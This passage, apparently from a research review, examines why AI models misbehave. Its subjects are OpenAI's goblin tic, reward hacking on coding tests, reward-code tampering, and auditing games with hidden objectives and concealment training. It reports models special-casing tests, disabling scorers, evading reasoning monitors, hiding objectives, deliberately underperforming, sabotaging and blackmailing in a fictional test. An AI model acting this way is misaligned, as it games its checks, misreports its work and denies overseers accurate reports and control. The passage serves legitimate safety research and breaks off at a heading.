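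GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and that training may have included the Nerdy personality. The increase could therefore have come from the old reward signal, from the goblins in the fine-tuning data, or from both, so it doesn't show that the habit no longer needed the reward.

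### Classifying the goblins

In Nerdy answers, the goblins were a specification failure, because the reward signal favored them during training and they became more common. A single goblin may do no harm, though, and OpenAI describes one as potentially charming. A grader that scores one answer at a time can't account for the same joke appearing in thousands of others. Each score might have been defensible on its own, even though together the scores favored repetition that nobody wanted.

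The objective-based and generalization-based definitions from the pull-request discussion classify goblins in ordinary answers differently. By the objective-based definition, the goal OpenAI built was playful language only under the Nerdy prompt, so a goblin in an answer about ovens departed from that goal and counts as goal misgeneralization. One could also treat the scoring signal as the goal, without that restriction. OpenAI could run the signal on ordinary answers, and if it favored goblins there too, the goblins would count as a specification failure. That would mean judging the model by rewards it never received, which is what Shah's critic objected to.

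Under the generalization-based definition, the whole case is a specification failure, including the habit's spread to ordinary prompts, because some of the training feedback was bad. Applying the definition to each prompt separately could make the ordinary prompts cases of goal misgeneralization, but they were not new to the model in the way that a moved coin was new to the CoinRun agent. Ordinary conversations were presumably a large part of the training, and the other rewards did too little to suppress the habit there.

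| Where the goblins appeared | Objective-based | Generalization-based |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy answers | Specification failure | Specification failure |
| Ordinary answers, through transfer | Goal misgeneralization, if the built goal covered only Nerdy | Specification failure, judging the training as a whole |
| Ordinary answers, through fine-tuning examples | Specification failure | Specification failure |

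The last row follows because the examples developers choose are part of the specification, even when those examples include the goblins by accident. If the loop worked as OpenAI suspects, a wrong generalization in one round of training became part of the specification for the next.

"Goal" is also a strong word for a verbal tic. Shah and colleagues use it only for behavior that solves some task well, and mentioning goblins hardly counts as one. It may be more accurate to say that a habit generalized too widely. Either way, OpenAI had to decide whether to change the reward, the examples or how far the training reached.

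### What the fixes can and can't show

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late to affect GPT-5.5. When employees testing that model in Codex noticed that it kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo.

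Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but the drop is not evidence of what the training had caused. Nerdy responses accounted for two thirds of all mentions, so giving those users ordinary answers would have reduced mentions by about 66 percent without any change to the model's weights.

The Codex instruction is easier to study because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. Anyone can run the same requests with and without the instruction and compare how often goblins appear. This tests only the effect of the prompt, which suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model.

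OpenAI reports no run in which it removed only the reward signal and retrained the model, and its evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The audit directly supports the claim that the reward favored the words under the Nerdy prompt. The evidence that the habit transferred is that two rates rose together. For the fine-tuning loop, OpenAI shows that the examples existed but not how much they changed the model. Bogdanovici notes that the post also omits absolute rates, confidence intervals and the distribution across types of task. Bogdanovici adds that the post does not report how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward, the fine-tuning data, or users who picked up the model's style and fed it back.

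Four training runs could separate the two main causes. OpenAI would train with and without the Nerdy reward, and in each case with and without the creature words in the fine-tuning data, then test all four models with and without the Nerdy prompt. If removing the reward eliminated goblins from ordinary answers even with the creature words still in the data, the loop would have mattered little. If goblins persisted without the reward until OpenAI also removed those words, the fine-tuning examples would have been enough to sustain the habit.

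No later report seems to give goblin rates for the models that OpenAI trained after the fixes. Even a large drop would leave the cause partly uncertain, because OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered the data for the same models.

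## Cheating on coding tests: with and without a reward for it

Outsiders could not query the reward signal behind ChatGPT's goblins, but the grader for a coding task is usually an ordinary program that people can read. Developers give the model a programming problem, run its code on a set of tests that each supply an input and check the output, and reward the model if the tests pass. A model can pass without solving the problem by writing code that checks for the test inputs and returns their expected outputs. Programmers call this special-casing. The model can also rewrite the tests or tamper with the program that runs them.

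### How a cheat earns full marks

*SimHack* (2026) describes a coding environment with a deliberate flaw. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but never shows that function. The model can therefore write its own version, and the flawed check runs it. The reward is

r = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [the code passes the real tests or the flawed check]

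where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. A correct solution and a successful cheat both earn 3.5, so an audit that compared only those two outputs would find no preference for cheating. But on a hard problem the model often has no correct solution to offer. If an honest attempt always compiles and solves the problem with probability p, it earns 0.5 + 3p on average, and a reliable cheat earns 3(1 − p) more. That is 0.3 on problems the model solves nine times in ten, and 2.4 on problems it solves twice in ten. An auditor has to compare the cheat with the honest attempts the model would really have made, including the failures.

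*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that rising rewards during training can hide a growing share of cheats. It argues that even a complete record of the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and anything computed from these can't expose them. If the checker passed 1,000 answers, its verdicts are the same whether all 1,000 are correct or 400 are cheats. Finding the cheats requires judging the answers by another standard, such as hidden tests or a careful reading of the code.

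*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts an answer as a cheat if it earns the flawed reward but fails once researchers remove the loophole. In one experiment, math prompts contained a hint that gave away the answer. A small Qwen model learned to copy the hint, then failed when the researchers swapped in a wrong one. This test identifies cheating but doesn't show why the model cheated.

### Cheating that developers traced to their own tests

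In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a training run in which a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers, exploited flaws in its coding environments. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the developers patched the environments and the reward as each new exploit appeared. The cause is fairly clear in such cases because the developer can see both the cheating output and the reward it earned. This is the same kind of specification failure as the boat circling in the lagoon.

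Anthropic found a similar match for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes returned the expected test values directly or changed the tests to agree with its code. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, this happened mostly after several attempts at a task, and automated classifiers found the same pattern in training transcripts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report Anthropic's claim that the model special-cased tests at least partly because training had rewarded special-casing. The timing fits the arithmetic above, since cheating gains the most reward when honest attempts keep failing.

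"At least in part" leaves the size of the effect open. *Steering RL Training* shows how to measure it in a small environment. The researchers trained one baseline without the loophole and every other run with it, then compared the rates of cheating. Developers of large models usually have to work from transcripts instead, and they don't always find a match, as with the hacking incidents of 2026.

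### What METR could see from outside

METR is a research organization that tests how well AI models work on their own. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating by OpenAI's o3 and other released models on software and AI research tasks. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that searched the running software for the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned that answer. The code also disabled a function the scoring system needed to measure speed.

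o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one broad set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the research tasks may have prompted cheating because they showed the model the entire scoring function. They may also simply have been harder. Both rates could be too low, because METR's two ways of finding cheats each missed some that the other caught.

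Misunderstanding doesn't explain the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

o3 earned no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. METR nevertheless treats the cheating as evidence that the model had learned to cheat for reward in training, in environments that were presumably similar. One odd habit supports this. On a task that asked o3 to build a system for solving programming contest problems, it often wrote code to read the answers, although the task supplied none. METR counted this as cheating because training seemed likely to have instilled it. A habit of looking for answers where there are none is hard to explain by the task itself.

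But METR had no access to the training rewards. OpenAI did share some of o3's reasoning, in which METR found plans to cheat, but those plans don't show what taught the model to cheat.

Comparisons between open models support METR's inference but don't prove it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited its tasks more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in others. The researchers suggest that the training, much of which involved coding, may have rewarded similar cheats, or that the models may have generalized from harmless reasoning. Part of the increase may also reflect better skills, since some of the models without this training couldn't make enough progress on the harder tasks to cheat.

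Models can also start to cheat with no further training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions exploited task specifications after reflecting on their earlier attempts within the same conversation. These commercial models had long training histories, so earlier rewards for cheating may have contributed.

The strength of METR's inference depends on how often a model would cheat if training had never rewarded it for cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator is 70 percent sure that a model's training rewarded cheating, and that such a model would cheat on METR's tasks with probability 0.8. If a model without those rewards would cheat with probability 0.3, seeing the model cheat raises the investigator's confidence to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.09), or about 86 percent. If a model without those rewards would cheat with probability 0.6, confidence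 rises to only about 76 percent.

### Small cheats rewarded, a larger one learned

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks in which cheating could earn reward, starting with one that rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear. They then gave the model a chance to edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in well under 1 percent of trials, although nothing in its training had rewarded that act. Google DeepMind's safety plan cites the result as a mixture of specification failure and goal misgeneralization.

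When Denison and colleagues then trained the model not to exploit the earlier tasks, tampering became rarer but did not disappear. The earlier rewards may still have contributed to the remaining tampering, because a habit can survive extra training, as it did in the models that kept choosing option A. Rare behavior is also hard to measure. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 10,000 trials produces only about ten cases, and chance often moves that count by three or more.

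Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the overall evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a label for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. They note that the rates are low and that such behavior has not been confirmed to emerge under natural conditions.

### Training that rewarded no cheating at all

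Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested METR's inference by trying to produce a cheating model without ever reinforcing a cheat. They used coding problems that came with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct solution fails the wrong test, so a model can pass every test only by special-casing. The experiment had four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, or it would get no reward. It cheated in 28 percent of its answers.
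2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, favored the honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples, each consisting of the model's reasoning and an honest solution.
3. They removed the system prompt that encouraged cheating and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples. They call this change of prompt re-contextualization.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same type, with and without the encouraging prompt.

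The re-contextualized model cheated significantly more often than the original. A second copy, trained on the same honest answers but with the encouraging prompt left in place, cheated less often, so the difference between the two copies must have come from the prompt.

Some readers doubted that the labels were perfect, since a language model had judged which answers were cheats. With only 146 examples, the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge because the model picked between a special-cased program and an honest one.

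Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when they appear unrelated to it. This works mainly when both models come from the same base model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, re-contextualized training led to more cheating than training with the original prompt. Subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

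Azarbal and colleagues think the cause was the reasoning in the retained examples. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noticed that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, it considered adding a condition to work around the wrong test and then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches a model to produce the reasoning as well as the answer, even without a prompt that calls for it.

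This explanation can account for the opposite results in different models if we split the rate of cheating into two parts:

P(cheats) = P(considers cheating) × P(cheats, once it considers it)

The retained examples would make the model more likely to consider cheating, because they contain thoughts about passing the tests, but less likely to go through with it, because every answer is honest. In an invented example, a model considers cheating on 10 percent of problems and goes through with it half the time, so it cheats on 5 percent. After training, it considers cheating on 40 percent and goes through with it a quarter of the time, so it cheats on 10 percent. If a model already considered cheating on 90 percent of problems, and only the chance of going through with it fell from a half to a quarter, its cheating rate would fall from 45 to 22.5 percent. One reader proposed a similar explanation.

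The experiment was limited to one kind of coding task and used supervised fine-tuning on filtered examples instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers did not train on the answers alone, without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They found that re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheats. But one reader objected that the ordinary training had kept the prompt that asked for cheating, which makes the comparison less striking. The researchers also wrote that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

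### Where the perfect-labels result fits

The result doesn't fit neatly as either a specification failure or goal misgeneralization. The training examples contained no cheats, so the specification did not favor cheating. Every problem also included a wrong test, so writing correct code and passing the tests always required different answers, and the training favored correct code each time. Azarbal and colleagues also note that their training data did not underspecify the task.

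One reader commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* argued that filtering made training differ from testing, because the researchers removed the model's cheats only in training. That is true of the model's answers, but the problems came from the same source and one test condition used the training prompt, so the situations hadn't changed.

Thinking about cheating and actually cheating are best treated as separate behaviors. The specification includes the examples that developers choose, so it favored thinking about how to pass the faulty tests, and the model learned to do so. It never favored cheating. In every training example these thoughts led to an honest answer, but the model went on to act on them and cheat. As in Denison's experiment, the specification rewarded one habit and the model generalized from it to another, but here a search for rewarded cheats would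 have found none.

### Changing the prompt and leaving the answers alone

If a prompt that encourages cheating can protect a model from learning to cheat, developers could add such a prompt on purpose. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using training data that contained the bad behavior. In one setting, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that all special-cased the visible test. They trained one version with ordinary prompts and others with prompts asking for code that would pass the visible test but fail on other inputs. They then tested all the versions on ordinary prompts.

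The models trained with the added instruction cheated less and wrote more correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than it had before any training, even though every example it learned from was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse, so having a different prompt in training and testing was not enough on its own.

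Together, the experiments suggest that a model learns from the difference between the prompt's instructions and what the output does.

| Training | Prompt in training | Answers in training | Cheating under ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues, prompt kept | Asks for cheating | Honest | Fell |
| Azarbal and colleagues, re-contextualized | Ordinary | Honest, with some reasoning about the tests | Rose |
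| Wichers and colleagues, no added instruction | Ordinary | Cheats | High |
| Wichers and colleagues, inoculated | Asks for cheating | Cheats | Lower than without the instruction |

When the prompt asks the model to cheat and it does, the prompt already explains the cheating, so there is less reason for training to change the model's default behavior. When the prompt is ordinary but the model's reasoning focuses on passing the tests, the prompt doesn't explain that focus. Wichers and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis. They found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this. They couldn't make the comparison in a fifth case because the untrained model didn't follow any of the instructions.

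Inoculation works on more than one kind of failure, so its success doesn't identify the cause. Wichers and colleagues also trained a small Gemma model to praise users who proposed solutions to math problems. The users were always right, so always agreeing and agreeing only with correct solutions led to the same answers, as in goal misgeneralization. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct reduced its sycophancy toward users who were wrong. The result was fragile, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

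Those experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied the idea in a testbed for studying cheating in reinforcement learning, where a model can pass by replacing the function that checks its solution to a number puzzle. The researchers added a line describing this loophole to the training prompts. Two Qwen models exploited the loophole in nearly 100 percent of training answers. When the researchers removed the line for testing, cheating almost disappeared.

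A model that behaves well after release may still have cheated successfully throughout its training, so good behavior in deployment doesn't show that training never rewarded cheating. How far rewarded cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two families of open models on one set of coding exploits and testing them on others. Models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family generalized to the new exploits much more readily than Qwen models, which got better at them only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat.

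Changing the prompt during training may hide a behavior without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still misbehaved under some system prompts, including a benign one. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to comply when a prompt requested the bad behavior, and that the protection may weaken with longer training. Researchers who use such experiments to judge what a model has learned need to test it under many prompts.

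### Is it a flaw to score the output and ignore the reasons?

If developers reward only the final answer, they also reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. A correct program preceded by a plan to cheat gets the same reward as one preceded by careful work. Alex Turner, who suggested the perfect-labels experiment, takes its result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward, whatever goal the designers intended. On that view, a grader that checks only outputs misses the reasoning that training reinforces, so training on correct scores can still produce a model that cheats.

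One reader pointed out that Turner's claim goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more common, but not that training strengthens the internal process that produced the answer, which could differ from the written account. A developer who scores the written reasoning may therefore not be scoring the model's actual reasons.

Scoring the reasoning can also do more harm than good. METR cites work by Baker and colleagues, among others, in which strong pressure from a monitor taught models to evade the monitor rather than stop cheating. A developer who penalized every mention of special-casing might get a model that special-cases without mentioning it, and lose the main way of noticing. Azarbal acknowledged in the discussion that the results might seem to favor training against a monitor of the reasoning, and called this "the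 forbidden technique". METR prefers using a monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring function.

Leaving reasons unscored is therefore a gap in the specification, but calling it a mistake would be harsh when scoring them may do more damage. The perfect-labels result is an outer failure under the stricter version of Shah's generalization-based definition, which requires good feedback to reward the right output for the right reasons, and an inner failure under the looser version. Neither label helps a developer decide what to change. The missing answers-only run would be more useful. If cheating stopped rising without the reasoning, developers could leave the reasoning out of their fine-tuning examples without putting any pressure on the model to hide it. If cheating still rose, the habit would have to be in the honest code itself, and neither filtering the answers nor reading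 the reasoning would catch it.

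## A planted objective: testing whether investigators can find the cause

When OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to one reward signal, nobody could check the conclusion against a known answer. The same is true of most diagnoses of released models. Investigators can miss the real cause or settle on a plausible one that had little effect, and either mistake can go unnoticed. Researchers can count these mistakes only in models whose training history they already know.

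In an auditing game, one group deliberately trains a model to have a particular flaw, and investigators who don't know the flaw try to find it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) presents these games as a way to check whether an audit catches everything. Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favor, trained it to hide this, and had four teams investigate it.

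### How to plant an objective

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. The training had three stages.

In the first stage, which imitated extra pretraining, the model learned from synthetic documents about 52 reward model biases that the researchers had made up. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish, and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. Real reward models have more mundane biases, such as the preference for redundant spacing that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found in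 a leading open model.

The second stage rewarded the model for exploiting the biases. Marks and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, while the replication used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers. For each prompt, the replicators drew four answers under an instruction to maximize the reward model's score and two without it. They then scored each answer with a classifier:

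r = number of biases that fitted the situation and that the answer exploited

They marked the two highest-scoring answers as preferred and the two lowest as rejected. This is a specification failure that the researchers built in.

They excluded five biases from this stage by removing every example in which one of the five applied or the model had exploited it. Training therefore rewarded 46 biases. The remaining bias was apparently a supposed dislike of answers that admit to flaws in a model's training, which matched the aim of the third stage.

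In that stage, an automated questioner tried to make the model reveal its objective, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that hid it. Afterwards the questioner almost never succeeded, even when the researchers had told it what the objective was.

### Why five biases went unrewarded

A model that puts chocolate in onion soup may have learned only a habit of adding chocolate. Training rewarded acting on each of the 46 biases, so a model with 46 separate habits would behave the same on them as a model that aims to please reward models. The five held-out biases can distinguish between these two models. For example, reward models supposedly prefer Spanish answers containing a color word. The model had read about this bias, but training never rewarded it for acting on it. If preference training makes the model add color words to Spanish answers more often, it has learned something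 broader than a set of rewarded habits.

The Llama model exploited the held-out biases more after preference training than after training on the documents alone, and the rate stayed about as high after concealment training. The documents-only stage is the right baseline because a model may act on the documents' content without being rewarded for it.

However, a model might also have learned to satisfy any preference it reads about, whoever holds it. To check this, the researchers described a new bias in a set of news articles, attributing it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. They then asked the model about an unrelated article and checked whether its answer followed the new bias.

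| What the model learned | Rewarded biases | Held-out biases | New bias in an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | Exploits them | No increase | Ignores it |
| Satisfy any preference it reads about | Exploits them | Increase | Follows it, whoever holds it |
| Please reward models | Exploits them | Increase | Follows it more if a reward model holds it |

In the original model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the gap between reward models and other sources grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their model internalized the objective, but the evidence for a goal specific to reward models is weaker for Llama than for Haiku.

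The training method also mattered. When the replicators used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers instead of DPO, the model exploited the rewarded biases more than it had after training on the documents, but the held-out ones less. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where the answer could have used a held-out bias but didn't. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy that omission, whereas DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so an omission in both has no effect. If the filter missed omissions, it could also have missed a few exploits, so the claim that training never rewarded these biases depends on the filter's accuracy.

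### Three of four teams

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) adds that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team that knows the answer cannot repeat the test.

The teams' task was hard partly because of the concealment training, but that training mainly covered the model's answers as an assistant. Marks and colleagues tried to get around it by having the model write the user's next message or complete an unfinished passage about an assistant. One passage mentions an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and breaks off just before giving the root cause. Writing as the user revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and completing a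 passage did so in 11.4 percent.

If 11.4 percent of answers are revealing, an investigator needs about 25 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. At 1.2 percent, the investigator needs about 250 samples and must still recognize the revealing answer. In the replication, both techniques worked before the concealment training but almost never worked after it, so a technique's success in one game is weak evidence of how it would do against a model with different concealment training.

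Investigators have done worse in other auditing games. Kocher and colleagues describe one with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

### AI agents as investigators

AI agents can play the same game many times because each run starts without knowledge of the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an investigator agent that can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine activity inside the network. The agent solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13 percent of runs and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

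Pooling ten independent runs that each have a 13 percent chance of success gives about a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But someone or something still has to pick a right answer from a pool in which most answers are wrong. Both percentages may be too high for a new case, because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it.

Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training passages by meaning, were key to winning. An investigator who notices odd chocolate in recipes can search the training data for chocolate and find documents explaining that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include it. An interpretability tool can connect behaviors that look unrelated. In the replication, one sparse autoencoder feature activated when the Llama model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and when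 it read the invented documents. But the feature also responds to ordinary text about chemistry and technology, and the replicators aren't sure that it would have led a team to the answer.

AuditBench extends the test from a single objective to 14 behaviors, such as flattery, subtle support for Russian interests and passing off hardcoded test results as solutions. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, through documents describing it or chats demonstrating it, and used two kinds of concealment training, producing 56 models. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then studied each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behavior.

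With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many opening passages for the target model to complete, raised this to 58.0 percent. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group.

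The agent often failed to find the right answer even when it had good evidence. On a model that hardcoded test results, the interpretability tool found features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the basic text-completion tool, it never used it. Tools could also mislead the agent. One tool steered the model's internal activity toward honesty, which often led the model to confess to faults it didn't have and reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent.

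A test of audits also needs models with nothing to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company and two benign models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Coin flips would classify all five correctly about 1 time in 32. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so the test shows only that the audit can catch open sabotage.

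### Training a model to report on itself

Directly asking a model what it learned in training is unreliable, even when it has no reason to hide anything. *Did you lie?* (2026) ran a test using the objective from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In that test, it asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 model, which had no planted objective, 22 yes-or-no questions. The model wrongly answered yes to four of them, including whether it had a hidden objective.

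In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such reports more accurate. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have different known behaviors and wrote a description of each behavior. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy it was added to describe its own behavior. Finally, they trained the adapter further to favor accurate descriptions over invented ones.

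On AuditBench, an agent using this adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time, against 53 percent for the next-best tool in the comparison. The current version of AuditBench reports 58.0 percent for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller. Still, the adapter was not trained on any AuditBench models, and it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on the Llama model that exploits reward-model biases. Across 100 general questions, the model described 16 of its 52 planted biases with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a held-out bias. The model never stated the objective behind the biases, which was to score well with reward models.

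There are at least two possible reasons the adapter didn't report an overall aim. It learned from models with one behavior each, so it had little practice describing an aim that connects dozens of behaviors. Or the Llama model may have no such aim, which would fit its weak result on the news-article test. The adapter's failure to report an aim doesn't show which explanation is right.

False reports are a serious problem. When applied to models without the behaviors it was trained on, the adapter often reports those behaviors anyway. On the two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0 percent of its reports mentioned hidden underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent on similar models without that flaw, so one such report only about doubles the odds that the flaw is real. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* matched the adapter's detection rate by steering the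 model's internal activity toward a particular persona, and found that changing the opening words of a reply could induce false reports almost every time.

### Are planted objectives too easy to find?

All these success rates come from models that researchers trained to misbehave, and natural failures may be harder to find. AuditBench acknowledges that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually over a long training run.

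Kocher and colleagues show how clear those traces can be. Their method runs a fine-tuned model and its original over ordinary web text and compares the scores that the two give to each possible next word fragment, or token:

Δ(token) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original model

At each position, the researchers list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears on these lists. For the Llama model that exploits reward-model biases, the most frequent tokens included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements. Overall, the tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The input was random text, and the researchers never asked the model about any bias. With Spanish and multilingual text, color words appeared, matching the held-out bias about Spanish answers.

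The color words may reflect documents the model read in the first stage, whether or not it ever acts on the bias. So the comparison can show what a model's training was about, but not which parts became goals.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning weakens such traces. This made an earlier method less effective, and the method of Kocher and colleagues still outperformed it even with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. But a commercial model's later training is a much harder setting because it covers thousands of behaviors at once.

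A planted flaw can also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against the untrained Qwen3-14B before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and the lower confidence bound on its lead over the untrained model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If an investigator fails to find a behavior that the model rarely shows, the test may be at fault.

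Planted cases are harder than natural ones in one respect. The researchers trained most of these models to hide their flaws, while users could see ChatGPT's goblins and METR could read o3's plans to cheat. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well investigators would do on natural cases. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests building test models through training that could plausibly have produced the same flaw by accident, so that findings are more likely to apply to natural cases. By that standard, the second stage of Marks and colleagues' procedure is more realistic than the first, because real graders do reward exploits, whereas a real training set is unlikely to contain a catalog of 52 biases.

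### Finding the goal without finding the cause

Suppose an investigator correctly concludes that a model tries to score well with reward models. This goal could come from a specification failure, if the model's graders rewarded exploits, or from goal misgeneralization, if helping the user and scoring well with the grader always called for the same answer in training. The model may also have learned the goal from pretraining text about AI systems that seek reward. The investigator's conclusion is consistent with all three causes, and each needs a different fix.

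Self-reports don't reliably show which of these happened. Shenoy and colleagues also tested models that a simulated attacker had trained, through encrypted messages, to comply with harmful requests. With the adapter, seven of nine models reported at least once that they no longer refused such requests, but none mentioned the encryption. The researchers attribute this to the cipher names appearing only in the users' messages, which the model had never learned to produce. The adapter therefore reports what the model does, but may leave out the circumstances in which it learned to do it.

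Searching the training data comes closer to identifying the cause because it can find both the documents and the rewarded answers, but only retraining without them could prove their effect. The replication made part of this comparison. Measuring the Llama model after each stage showed that the documents taught it about the biases and that preference training made it exploit them more. Replacing DPO with supervised fine-tuning showed that exploitation of the held-out biases depended on the training method as well as on which answers scored well.

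AuditBench could be used to test diagnosis directly, since it contains the same 14 behaviors planted in two ways, through documents and through demonstrations. Researchers could ask an investigator which method produced a given model and check the answer. The benchmark currently scores only whether the investigator names the behavior.

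## Claude's blackmail: three explanations and the retraining experiments

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can check explanations against the cause they already know. Anthropic could not do this when it tried to explain why Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. But it could retrain models, and in May 2026 it published a series of retraining experiments. They give better evidence about the cause than OpenAI gave for the goblins, although they leave one explanation almost untested.

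### The test

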